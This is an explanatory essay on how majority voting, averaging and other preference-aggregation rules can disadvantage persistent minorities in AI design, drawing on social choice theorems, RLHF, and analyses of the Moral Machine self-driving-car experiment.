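# Why majority voting and preference aggregation can fail minorities in decisions about AI systems

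## How preferences are combined, and how a minority can lose

Preference aggregation is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective choice, ranking or score. Elections and average restaurant ratings are familiar examples. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also aggregate preferences when they ask many people how a system should behave and then build one system for all of them. That system might be a self-driving car that must trade a passenger's safety against a pedestrian's, a filter that hides some comments, or a chatbot that answers a disputed moral question the same way for everyone. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that attempts to align AI with human values tend to pool people's views, often implicitly or indirectly.

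Under majority rule, the most familiar procedure, the winner between two options is the one that more than half of the voters prefer. Another method adds up how much each person gains or loses and picks the option with the best total. A third, maximin, picks the option whose worst-off person or group does best. Social choice theory compares such rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda.

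Under any rule for combining preferences, the result binds people who wanted something else. Decisions about AI systems also affect people whom nobody consulted. A pedestrian, for example, is an affected party of a self-driving car, meaning someone whose life the system changes whether or not they use it or had any say in it.

### Losing once and losing every time

Suppose 100 people settle ten yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and every question splits them 60 to 40. Forty people lose each vote. That isn't unjust in itself, since somebody has to lose when people disagree, and everyone's vote counted equally. The fairness of the ten votes together depends on whether the same forty people lose each time.

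If people who lose together on one question are on opposite sides of the next, everyone wins often. When 100 people decide ten questions by votes of sixty to forty, there are 600 individual wins, or six per person if they happen to be spread evenly. If the splits were random, a given person's chance of losing all ten votes would be 0.4 to the tenth power, about one in ten thousand. But if the same sixty people vote together on every question, they get all 600 wins, and the other forty lose every time.

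A group in the position of those forty is a persistent minority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives the example of indigenous peoples living within developed societies, and distinguishes their problem from the tyranny of the majority. The majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well, but the two never agree on what good treatment is. The entry explains the harm using the philosopher Thomas Christiano's argument that democracy has authority because it publicly treats citizens as equals by giving each an equal say. People need that say to correct for other people's biases and to shape a world that makes sense to them. A group that never gets its way gets neither benefit, which weakens the majority's claim to the group's obedience.

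This argument depends on distinguishing voice from outcome. Voice is the power to propose options, argue, block a decision or change it. A person can get a good outcome without any voice, as a well-treated child does. The forty formally have a voice because they vote, but their votes never change anything. A designer who gave them what he thought they needed would improve their outcomes, but their votes would still have no effect.

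But a group that keeps losing does not always have a grievance. Suppose the forty lost all ten votes because each time they were trying to strip some of their neighbours of equal rights. The principle of public equality makes persistent defeat troubling, but it also rules out those proposals, so the forty could hardly appeal to it.

One remedy is to consider a series of decisions together. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, model an AI system as a voting rule that takes in people's stated preferences and returns an output. They then ask whether it systematically disregards some groups over time. They describe a standard of proportionality, under which a group that makes up x% of the people should be able to influence at least x% of the decisions. For the forty, that means four questions out of ten. Random dictatorship, in which one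 ballot is drawn at random for each question and followed, would give the same result on average. Saunders, in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, defends deciding by one random vote as both democratic and egalitarian. Proportionality does reduce how often people get their way overall. If the sixty decide six questions and the forty decide four, the total falls from 600 wins to 520, but neither group loses every time.

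### One proposal under three rules

Counting wins treats every win as equally important to the winner, but wins seldom matter equally. Suppose 100 people start from the same position and consider three proposals. Suppose also that numbers can measure how much better or worse off each proposal would leave each person compared with doing nothing, which scores zero. (Whether such numbers can be compared between people is a separate dispute.)

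| Proposal | Majority rule | Sum of gains and losses | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people gain 1, 40 lose 3 | passes, 60 to 40 | fails: 60 − 120 = −60 | fails: the worst-off fall to −3 |
| 90 people gain 1, 10 lose 3 | passes, 90 to 10 | passes: 90 − 30 = +60 | fails: the worst-off fall to −3 |
| 99 people gain 5, 1 loses 0.1 | passes, 99 to 1 | passes: 495 − 0.1 = +494.9 | fails: the worst-off falls to −0.1 |

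Under majority rule, a proposal can pass by 60 votes to 40 even if it does twice as much harm as good, because votes do not measure how much each voter cares. Comparing total gains with total losses would prevent this. But if only ten of the hundred people lose, and each winner gains and each loser loses as much as before, total gains exceed total losses and the proposal passes. A small minority therefore cannot rely on this comparison to protect it, however accurately someone measures its losses.

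Maximin protects the ten. The usual argument for it relies on the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing which position in society they will hold. Someone who might turn out to be one of the ten has a reason to guard against that position. The proposal with ninety-nine winners shows the drawback, which critics of maximin have emphasised: it blocks a large benefit to nearly everyone because of a loss that one person may barely notice. Maximin also favours whoever is worst off, who need not be the person who lost the vote, so its verdict depends on where people start. If the lone loser had started at 10 and everyone else at 0, the proposal would have raised the worst-off from 0 to 5, and maximin would have approved it.

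All three rules take the proposal as given, but having a voice also includes helping to write it. If the gains were money, the ten could propose amending the second proposal so that each of the ninety pays 0.4 into a fund, which gives 3.6 to each of the ten. Everyone would then end up 0.6 better off, and the amended version would pass under every rule in the table if the alternative were doing nothing. But it would lose a majority vote against the original 90 to 10, because the ninety would rather keep the full point, so the power to propose is worth little to the ten unless they can also block something.

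### The case for majority rule, and the worry about it

Majority rule has a strong defence all the same. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May looked for every rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

- The rule gives a result for any combination of votes (universal domain).
- Exchanging ballots between voters makes no difference to the result (anonymity).
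- If every voter switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality).
- If some voters move towards an option and nobody moves away, the result never shifts against that option, and a tie breaks in its favour (positive responsiveness).

May's theorem shows that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result for every set of ballots, treat all voters equally (anonymity), treat both options equally (neutrality), and let one voter's shift toward an option break a tie in its favour (positive responsiveness). Changing the rule to protect a minority means giving up at least one of these conditions. Extra votes for the minority violate anonymity, and a two-thirds requirement for change violates neutrality because it favours the status quo. The theorem does not cover lotteries, because it applies only to rules that assign one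 definite result to each set of ballots.

A second defence is the Rae-Taylor theorem, which shows that majority rule gives every voter the best chance of getting their way if each voter is equally likely to prefer either option. The proof assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, weighting each person's vote in proportion to their stake produces the highest total benefit. In the first proposal above, each of the forty would cast three votes, and the proposal would fail 120 to 60. The Rae-Taylor argument also applies to voters who do not know how often they will be in the majority, but members of a persistent minority know that they rarely will be.

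The worry about majorities predates these theorems. In the tenth of the *Federalist* papers (1787), James Madison feared that an "overbearing majority" would trample the rights of the smaller party. He hoped that a large republic would contain so many competing interests that a lasting majority would be hard to assemble; in effect, he was relying on cross-cutting divisions. In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville observed that people commonly accept that one man with absolute power may misuse it against his adversaries, and asked "why should not a majority be liable to the same reproach?" (reproduced in Democracy Web's *Majority Rule, Minority Rights*).

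John Stuart Mill favoured democracy because giving everyone a share of power forces rulers to consider more people's interests. In support of this view, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. But Mill also feared the pressure of prevailing opinion on anyone who lived differently, and he backed proportional representation so that minorities would have their own members of parliament. The American legal scholar Lani Guinier came closest to addressing the case in which the same sixty people always outvote the same forty. In *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), she argued that a fixed majority that wins everything has no claim to rule alone, and she proposed that groups take turns. Her model was her young son's answer to a puzzle in a children's magazine, in which four children want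 to play tag and two want to play hide-and-seek. He said they would play both, first one and then the other.

In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that giving each ballot equal weight does not amount to equality. Majority rule serves equality as defined by a set of formal conditions, but this defence overlooks the power people gain from being in a larger group, so it cannot explain the inequality that persistent minorities face. Bachmann and colleagues raise a related doubt about anonymity in AI. A developer can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone, and stakeholders may deserve different consideration when a system affects them to different degrees.

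However, *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, warns that special protections have often served minorities who were already powerful. It argues for few but robust limits on majorities, which would protect minority rights among other things. The same caution applies to AI, because a company's engineers are also a minority, and a rule that lets small groups block decisions could serve them better than it serves welfare claimants.

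### Arrow, Sen and what they do not prove

So far every choice has had two options. With three, the majority's preferences can run in a circle, leaving no best option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with three voters. One ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

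The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is general. Under Arrow's theorem, no procedure for turning people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can meet all of the following conditions. The procedure must work for whatever rankings people have and never produce a circle. It must put one option above another if everybody does, and its ordering of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Finally, it must not let any single person's preferences always prevail.

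Voting systems in use give up some desirable properties. The Borda count, for instance, awards points for each place in each voter's ranking and picks the option with the highest total, so the result between two options can depend on how voters rank the others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fifteen voters rank four options, and option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter, who prefers x to z, then moves x from second place to first and z from third to last. No one's preference between x and z has changed, but x now wins by 52 to 51, even though eight of the fifteen voters prefer z. A rule other than majority rule can therefore let a minority prevail, but here that depends on how one voter ranks the other options, and a voter could lie about that ranking to change the result.

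Amartya Sen, another economist, found a conflict between rights and unanimity. He imagined two men, Lewd and Prude, and the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that nobody does. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is that he reads it himself to keep it from Lewd, and his last is that Lewd reads it. If each man has the right to decide about his own reading, society must rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", because Lewd prefers it, and "nobody reads" above "Prude reads", because Prude prefers it. But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so society's preferences again form a circle. Sen's theorem, the liberal paradox, is that no rule can accept all possible preferences, respect unanimous wishes and give even two people this kind of right without sometimes producing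 such a circle. Some critics blame meddlesome preferences, which they say a rule need not honour, and others reject Sen's way of formalising a right.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to chatbots. Developers train many chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators, whom a developer pays or recruits, compare pairs of answers. A second model, called the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Because annotators disagree, someone has to combine their judgments. Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can do this while respecting democratic norms, and he recommends that developers disclose the rule they use. He concludes from Sen's theorem that RLHF by democratic methods cannot respect every user's private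 ethical preferences, so he favours models aligned narrowly with particular groups of users over one model for everyone.

The disclosure proposal makes sense whatever one thinks of the theorems, but the impossibility claims need more care. Arrow's result covers procedures that receive only rankings and must handle every possible combination of them. If people can grade options on a common scale, or if their preferences line up from left to right, as they often do over tax rates, some procedures avoid the impossibility. RLHF usually collects only comparisons, which keeps it close to Arrow's setting, but a developer could gather richer information. Sen's result concerns a single choice that holds for everyone, whereas a chatbot can give two users different answers, which is one reason Mishra's own remedy is available. His example of Sen's paradox also fails, although the theorem itself still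 holds. In the example, two annotators rank three statements about a political party, but given their rankings, the statements can be ordered in a way that satisfies both the unanimity condition and the rights he assigns.

Minorities can lose even where Arrow's theorem does not apply. Mishra notes that the conclusion he draws from the theorem is different from the obvious fact that a democratic process leaves some minority unhappy. The theorem applies only when there are three or more options. The forty people who lost ten times in a row were voting on yes-or-no questions, where majority rule works exactly as May described, so solving Arrow's problem would not have helped them win any of those votes.

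### Decisions that come before the vote

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, identifies three questions that designers must settle before they can aggregate people's views: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers cannot leave these questions to the AI or to the public, because any process for consulting the public already includes answers to them. For example, Baum points out that women in the United States first won the vote when men voted to give it to them.

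Baum's example of standing is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Speed benefits the people inside, while energy use and pollution affect everyone else, who have no say in what the car learns. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on the car's programming. How preferences are measured can matter just as much. An environmentalist who drives fast will seem to prefer speed if the car learns from her driving, but efficiency if it learns from her answers about how she ought to drive. Baum also warns that aggregating preferences by "one individual, one vote" can lead to tyranny of the majority, but he does not assume that departing from this rule helps the weak. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from whoever talked to it most, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities that many other people did not want.

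Baum concludes that consulting society relieves designers of much less ethical responsibility than they may hope, and that the decisions they still have to make can matter more than whether to consult society at all. The decision that affects minorities most directly is standing, or whose views are counted, because even a perfectly fair rule for combining votes does nothing for people whose votes aren't collected.

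In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, contrasts two ways of involving the public. In the aggregating approach, an AI system continually collects and combines data on people's preferences. Gabriel objects that preferences are an unreliable guide to what people want, and that maximising preference satisfaction ignores how benefits and burdens are distributed. In the democratic approach, people arrive at principles for AI through voting, discussion and civic engagement. He argues that this can give the principles legitimacy, because people's active endorsement makes them binding in a way that a good justification alone would not.

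An AI system could infer a minority's preferences accurately from its members' behaviour and serve them well, even though no member had argued for anything or agreed to it. Majority voting does not secure a persistent minority's agreement either. Gabriel notes that it reflects autonomy because more people end up living under rules they endorsed, but the outvoted minority is not among them. He also describes two other protections. The first is rights, which he defines as individuals' claims against collectives. These claims resist aggregation, so no number of small gains to others can outweigh them. The second is a principle that people might choose behind a veil of ignorance, where they might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose by it. A strong version of this principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off.

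### Society in the loop

A "human in the loop" is a person who supervises an automated system and can correct it. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) argued that a supervisor is not enough for systems with broad effects on society, such as the software that controls millions of cars, because people disagree about what the supervisor should aim for. Rahwan proposed adding a social contract. Society would have to settle the trade-offs between values such as security and privacy, and decide which groups receive a system's benefits and which bear its burdens. In his example, software that puts too much weight on the safety of passengers, who pay for the car, may shift risk onto pedestrians.

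Rahwan named computational social choice, the study of aggregation rules that a computer can carry out, as a potential way to negotiate such trade-offs. He then described "an alternative approach" from social contract theory, citing the philosopher Derek Leben's algorithm for self-driving cars, which applies maximin to unavoidable accidents. He did not combine the two, and a single method could not simply follow both, because majority voting and maximin produced opposite results for all three proposals in the table above. Rahwan also included fundamental rights among the things that stakeholders must identify and the AI must respect, but he gave no procedure for cases where an aggregated preference conflicts with one of them.

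He also wrote about the limits of public engagement. He discussed the journalist Walter Lippmann's argument that no layperson can be fully informed about every policy question, and answered that experts still cannot dictate what a society should value. He did not address there whether the public's values might be those of the majority, at the expense of everyone else. By then, Rahwan and his colleagues were already gathering data on such values through the Moral Machine, an online survey that had collected over 30 million decisions about what self-driving cars should do in ethical dilemmas.

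## The Moral Machine and the averaging of moral judgments

The Moral Machine went online in June 2016. It showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked them whether it should stay on course or swerve. Somebody would die either way. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

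A session had 13 dilemmas. Each set one group of one to five characters against another, drawn from 20 characters that included doctors, athletes, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. One dilemma per session was entirely random. The other twelve tested six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: male or female, young or old, fit or large, higher or lower social status, human or pet, and more lives or fewer. The site also randomly varied three other factors, for nine in all: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Visitors had to pick one of the two outcomes, so someone who thought a car should ignore age altogether could not say so and could only answer as if age made no difference.

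The participants were volunteers who came because the site had gone viral, and Awad and colleagues describe them as close to the "internet-connected, tech-savvy population" that takes an interest in driverless cars. The researchers accepted this because recruiting a representative sample in each of hundreds of countries would have been close to impossible. Countries that resemble each other in other cultural surveys also gave similar answers here, which supports the data. But a sample can track differences between countries and still leave out the same sort of people in each of them, and those people will also have to cross roads in front of self-driving cars. The researchers warn policymakers against treating the results as the final word on what society prefers.

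### What the visitors preferred

For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more likely visitors were to spare a character with one attribute than a character with the opposite one, averaged over everything else in the scene. The largest effects were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect of age was 0.49, which means visitors spared the young in roughly three out of four dilemmas that set them against the old. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, by smaller but clear margins. *ConjointNet* (2025) points out that this kind of calculation requires a fully randomised design, which the experiment did not follow, so the small effects are less reliable than the large ones.

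Acting on these averages could hurt two groups. Some people hold an opinion that most visitors reject, such as that a car should never weigh one victim's social status against another's. Others are the kind of person most visitors would sacrifice, whatever their own opinions. In total, 492,921 visitors answered an optional survey on their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and splitting them by any of these never reversed a preference. Men and women both preferred to spare women. Older respondents, like younger ones, preferred to spare the young, so as a group they were not outvoted on a rule that would count against them.

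Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their nine effects were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one included Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to a victim's social status.

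*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reproduces some of the project's country scores, which run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest. On sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0. Japan's zero means only that no other ranked country had a weaker preference. Combining these preferences into a single global answer requires deciding how much each country counts. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so if every respondent counts equally, the largest national group has more than 4,000 times the weight of the smallest.

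### Four steps to an automatic decision

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the website's data to build a system that could choose for the car. Three of the Moral Machine's researchers, Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan, were among them. The system would choose only when the car had no technical way out of the dilemma and the law did not settle the matter. It works in four steps:

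1. Collect comparisons. The data held 18,254,285 of them, from 1,303,778 people.
2. Learn each person's preferences. The system describes an outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many doctors or children would die and whether the victims are passengers. For each person it finds the 23 weights that best explain that person's answers. These weights are the person's preference vector. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up gives the outcome a score, and the higher the score, the likelier the person is to prefer that outcome.
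3. Average the 1.3 million vectors into one.
4. When a dilemma arises, apply a voting rule to the preferences that the averaged vector implies.

The third step saves time during a crash. A car about to crash has a fraction of a second, too little time to run 1.3 million models, but engineers can average the models in advance.

The fourth step uses imaginary voters, generated from the averaged vector, instead of the 1.3 million people. In each learned model, a person's score for an outcome is the weighted sum plus a random error, so the same person might rank two outcomes differently on different occasions. The averaged vector also gets a random error, so it generates many possible rankings, some more likely than others. Noothigattu and colleagues treat these probabilities as vote shares, so a ranking that comes up 20% of the time counts as the ballot of 20% of the imaginary voters.

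Their Theorem 4.1 implies that when this electorate votes, the outcome with the highest score before the random error is a winner, alone or in a tie, under every rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic (moving a winner up in someone's ranking cannot make it lose). Plurality voting, the Borda count and other common rules meet these conditions. If outcome A has a higher score than outcome B, any ranking that puts A above B is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped, so a rule that meets the conditions and accepts B must accept A too.

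This is convenient for an engineer because the car only has to compute a few scores and pick the highest. Voting rules can give different winners when people's rankings conflict, but they agree here because the averaging has already removed the disagreement. The imaginary electorate consists of copies of one average person whose judgment wavers. If 70% of real people firmly wanted one thing and 30% firmly wanted the opposite, the electorate in step four would not contain two camps. Any benefit a minority gets from this system therefore comes from the averaging. The designers mention summarising the population as a mixture of several models as a possible alternative. That could keep the camps separate, but the theorem would no longer apply and someone would have to choose a voting rule.

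To see how much the averaging changed, Noothigattu and colleagues ran 3,000 test dilemmas and compared the averaged vector's choice with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. With two outcomes, a Borda count is the same as majority rule, so the average departed from the majority's choice in fewer than one in fifty of those cases. Averaging closely approximated a majority vote in this test, but that is no evidence that minorities do well.

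The individual vectors are also rough. Each person answered about 14 comparisons, which the designers acknowledge is too few to estimate 23 weights accurately. They add that the choice of features is contentious, since it is doubtful whether a car should consider gender or profession at all. They expect much of the noise in people's answers to cancel out in the average. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, a reanalysis that needed a moral profile for each person, kept only the 51,122 people out of 1.3 million who had answered all 13 dilemmas and had not taken part repeatedly.

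Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reanalyzed the Moral Machine data with Ariel Procaccia, one of the designers of the 2017 system. They fitted a preference vector to each of 200 visitors, which correctly predicted 60.1% of the choices they had held back, compared with 50% for random guessing. More complicated models did slightly worse. On a survey about who should get a donated kidney, the same method reached 87.8%. They also estimated how much including each person's answers helped or hurt every other person. When they repeated this on two random halves of the data, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.08. The Moral Machine data may therefore be good enough to estimate an average, but they are far too limited to show whom the average harms.

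### What a 30% minority wins

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied that question with a mathematical model. In the model, the population has two groups, a majority and a minority with a share α of less than half. Everyone in a group has the same preference vector. All vectors have the same length, so people with stronger feelings don't count for more. The difference between the two outcomes of a dilemma is equally likely to point in any direction. People report their vectors directly, which avoids the errors that come from inferring them.

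It helps to picture the two vectors as arrows from the same point. If the arrows coincide, the groups agree on everything, and if they point in opposite directions, 180 degrees apart, the groups disagree on everything. Because the dilemmas are evenly spread, the angle divided by 180 is the share of dilemmas that the groups dispute. At 90 degrees they dispute half. The averaged arrow lies somewhere between the two, and the minority's share of the disputes is:

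(angle between the average and the majority's arrow) ÷ (angle between the two groups' arrows)

Suppose the minority makes up 30% of the people, and its arrow points up while the majority's points right, 90 degrees away. The average arrow goes 0.7 to the right and 0.3 up, so its angle from the majority's arrow is arctan(0.3/0.7), or about 23.2 degrees. That is about 26% of the 90 degrees between the two groups' arrows, so the minority wins about 26% of the disputes.

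At 150 degrees, the minority's arrow extends 0.87 to the left and 0.5 up. Three-tenths of that is 0.26 to the left and 0.15 up, so the average extends only 0.44 to the right and 0.15 up. The angle from the majority's arrow shrinks to 18.8 degrees, and the minority's share falls to 12.5%.

| Angle between the groups | Share of dilemmas in dispute | Disputes a 30% minority wins if everyone is honest | Disputes it wins if both groups report strategically |
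|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | none |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | none |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | none |
| 170° | 94% | 4% | no stable outcome |

The share falls because the opposing parts of the two arrows cancel, and what remains points in the larger group's direction. The minority therefore does worst when it disagrees most often. At 170 degrees, the groups disagree on nearly every dilemma, and about 90% of all decisions go against the minority.

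Whether 26% is unfair depends on the standard. If the same two groups held a majority vote on each dilemma, the minority would never win a dispute, so averaging treats it better than voting would. Under averaging with a 70–30 split, the minority wins when the difference between the two outcomes' scores is more than 2.33 times (0.7 divided by 0.3) as large for its members as for the majority's. It therefore wins when it has much more at stake, as it would under the rule that adds up gains and losses. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that if each person's welfare is a weighted sum of an outcome's features, following the averaged vector gives the greatest total welfare. Feffer and colleagues measure the result against proportionality, which does not depend on stakes.

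The defence from total welfare needs vectors whose lengths measure how much people care. Feffer and colleagues make every length equal. Lengths vary in the 2017 system, but they mostly reflect how well the 23 numbers predict a person's answers, which is a poor measure of what that person stands to lose. Someone who always saved the passengers would get a long vector and a large influence on the average, while someone who agonised over each case and answered less predictably would get a short one. A perfectly consistent visitor could also get a short vector. Awad and colleagues mention the simple rule of always letting the car go straight on, but the 23 numbers do not record whether the car swerves, so answers that followed this rule would look almost random.

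It is harder to say how far the model applies to real populations. Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem persists when opinions vary within groups, but they analyse only uniform groups. The survey results suggest that the familiar demographic groups are not far apart. If two groups lean the same way on all nine factors, their arrows on those factors are less than 90 degrees apart, and averaging is nearly proportional when the angle is small. Groups defined by a shared outlook rather than by age or gender could still be much further apart. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that individuals in the Moral Machine data differ in both the direction and the strength of their preferences.

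### Reporting something other than the truth

Averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate. A diner who thinks a restaurant deserves three stars, and sees that it has four, can lower the average more by giving it one star than by giving it three. Feffer and colleagues show that in their model exaggeration helps the majority much more than the minority. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average exactly match the majority's true vector. The minority can turn the average away from the majority's reported vector by at most an angle whose sine is α/(1 − α), where α is the minority's share. For a minority of 30%, that angle is 25.4 degrees.

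In the 90-degree case, the majority's true arrow points right and the minority's points up. The majority can instead report an arrow tilted 25.4 degrees downward. Weighted by the majority's 70% share, that arrow has a downward component of 0.3, which cancels the minority's upward 0.3. The average then points exactly right, and the minority wins none of the disputes, when it would have won 26% if the majority had reported its true arrow. Neither group can do better by changing its report, so the outcome is stable (a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium).

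Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in every stable outcome. A stable outcome exists only if the angle between the groups' true arrows is less than 180 degrees minus the minority's limit, which for a 30% minority is 154.6 degrees. At 150 degrees, the share of disputes this minority wins falls from 12.5% to zero. At 170 degrees, no pair of reports is stable because at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

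They also argue, informally, that group members need not conspire if each person knows the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. That seems doubtful for a poll of 1.3 million people, where one person's report hardly moves the average and few would bother to calculate the best lie. Visitors to the Moral Machine also compared pictures rather than reporting vectors. The danger is more realistic when people know that a poll will set the rules for cars, and a motorists' or pedestrians' association can tell its members how to answer.

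### Medians, lotteries and vetoes

A median is harder to manipulate than an average, because an extreme answer counts no more than a moderate one on the same side of it. Feffer and colleagues consider the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each weight separately. In their model it gives nobody a reason to lie, but it is worse for the minority than averaging. More than half of the people report the majority's weight on every feature, so the middle value is always the majority's, even when everyone is honest.

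Random dictatorship does better on both counts. If the system draws one person at random and follows that person's vector, a 30% minority can expect to win 30% of disputes at any angle. Nobody gains by lying, since a false report matters only if the liar is drawn, and then it produces an outcome the liar likes less. But the economists who first studied such lotteries found them unattractive. They leave much to chance and ignore everyone except the person drawn, which is hard to accept when the decision is about who dies. A single draw for all cars would give the minority everything or nothing, while a new draw for each dilemma would give it about its share over time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the two methods have the same expected effect on everyone's welfare.

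A lottery also gives no weight to how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose 90 people would each gain 1 from some driving policy and 10 would each lose 20. The total is a loss of 110, yet a lottery adopts the policy nine times in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in such cases a random dictatorship can fall short of the best achievable total by any amount. In the four sets of real preferences they examined, including the Moral Machine's, the loss was limited because none contained a small group with very strong opposing preferences. A minority may therefore prefer an average of honestly reported preferences if it has one vital interest, or the lottery if it cares about every issue equally.

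Neither procedure lets a group block an option. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that do. These rules determine which options society should consider acceptable and leave the final choice for later. Under one of them, a group with 30% of the voters can block an option if none of its members approves of it and they all prefer more than 70% of the other options to it. In effect, each group can block its worst options in proportion to its size.

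Dong and colleagues tested several rules on 60 simulated decisions, each with 100 possible policies and 137 voters whose weights came from Moral Machine dilemmas. In all 60, at least one policy had every voter's approval, but a rule that accepted any policy that half the voters approved also admitted policies that some voters rejected. The proportional veto, however, admitted policies that fewer than half the voters approved. The researchers therefore combined the two ideas, so that a group's power to block a policy grows as support for that policy shrinks. Under the combined rule, a united 30% of voters can block up to 43% of the policies, and no policy passes without the approval of half the voters. A further step keeps only the unanimously approved policies whenever there are any.

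This is an attractive result, but it doesn't show that minorities needed the veto here. Across the 60 decisions, the simple majority threshold never accepted a policy that a group could have blocked with its proportional veto, whereas with the kidney data it did so in 37 of 60. The researchers also didn't ask real people which policies they could live with. They generated the approvals from the weights, so the number of universally acceptable policies depends partly on where they drew the line between approval and disapproval.

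### The German rule and the team's reply

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a panel of experts in ethics, law and technology, published the first official guidelines for such dilemmas. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as visitors to the Moral Machine did. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age, but leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

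Rule 9 contradicts one of the three strongest preferences in the data, and it would also exclude the weaker preferences for women, athletes and executives. Unlike any method of counting votes, it protects old or homeless pedestrians from this kind of discrimination even if every respondent favours such discrimination, including those who are old or homeless. The 2017 system applies legal constraints first, so the rule would take effect before the vote. However, the rule does not help a minority that disagrees about how to weigh passengers against pedestrians, or about how much jaywalking should count.

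A rule written by experts also overrides the public. Awad and colleagues do not think policymakers must follow the preference for sparing children, but they warn of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, the team opposes turning the Moral Machine's results directly into policy or giving them to engineers to code into cars. Many people hold racist, sexist or otherwise intolerant attitudes, and experts may reject such preferences. But experts still need to know what the public thinks, if only to explain why they decided otherwise, and online studies can reach many people whom polls and official comment periods miss. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that other scholars favour a similar "hybrid" of lay intuitions and expert judgment.

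If the average never controls a car, it matters much less that a minority wins 26% of disputes instead of 30%. But the team also suggests that policymakers might use citizens' preferences as a tiebreaker when experts disagree. Its example is the German commission, which recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but also prohibited offsetting one victim against another. If policymakers did this, the public's average would decide the hardest cases, and in those cases a minority would be as exposed to it as under the 2017 system.

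Researchers have also used the average to evaluate other AI systems. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a range of language models on up to 10,000 of these dilemmas each and scored them by their distance from the averaged human preferences of the 2018 experiment. A model that answered exactly as some minority of visitors did would score worse than one that matched the average, although real people hold both sets of views.

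## A self-driving car programmed to protect the worst-off person

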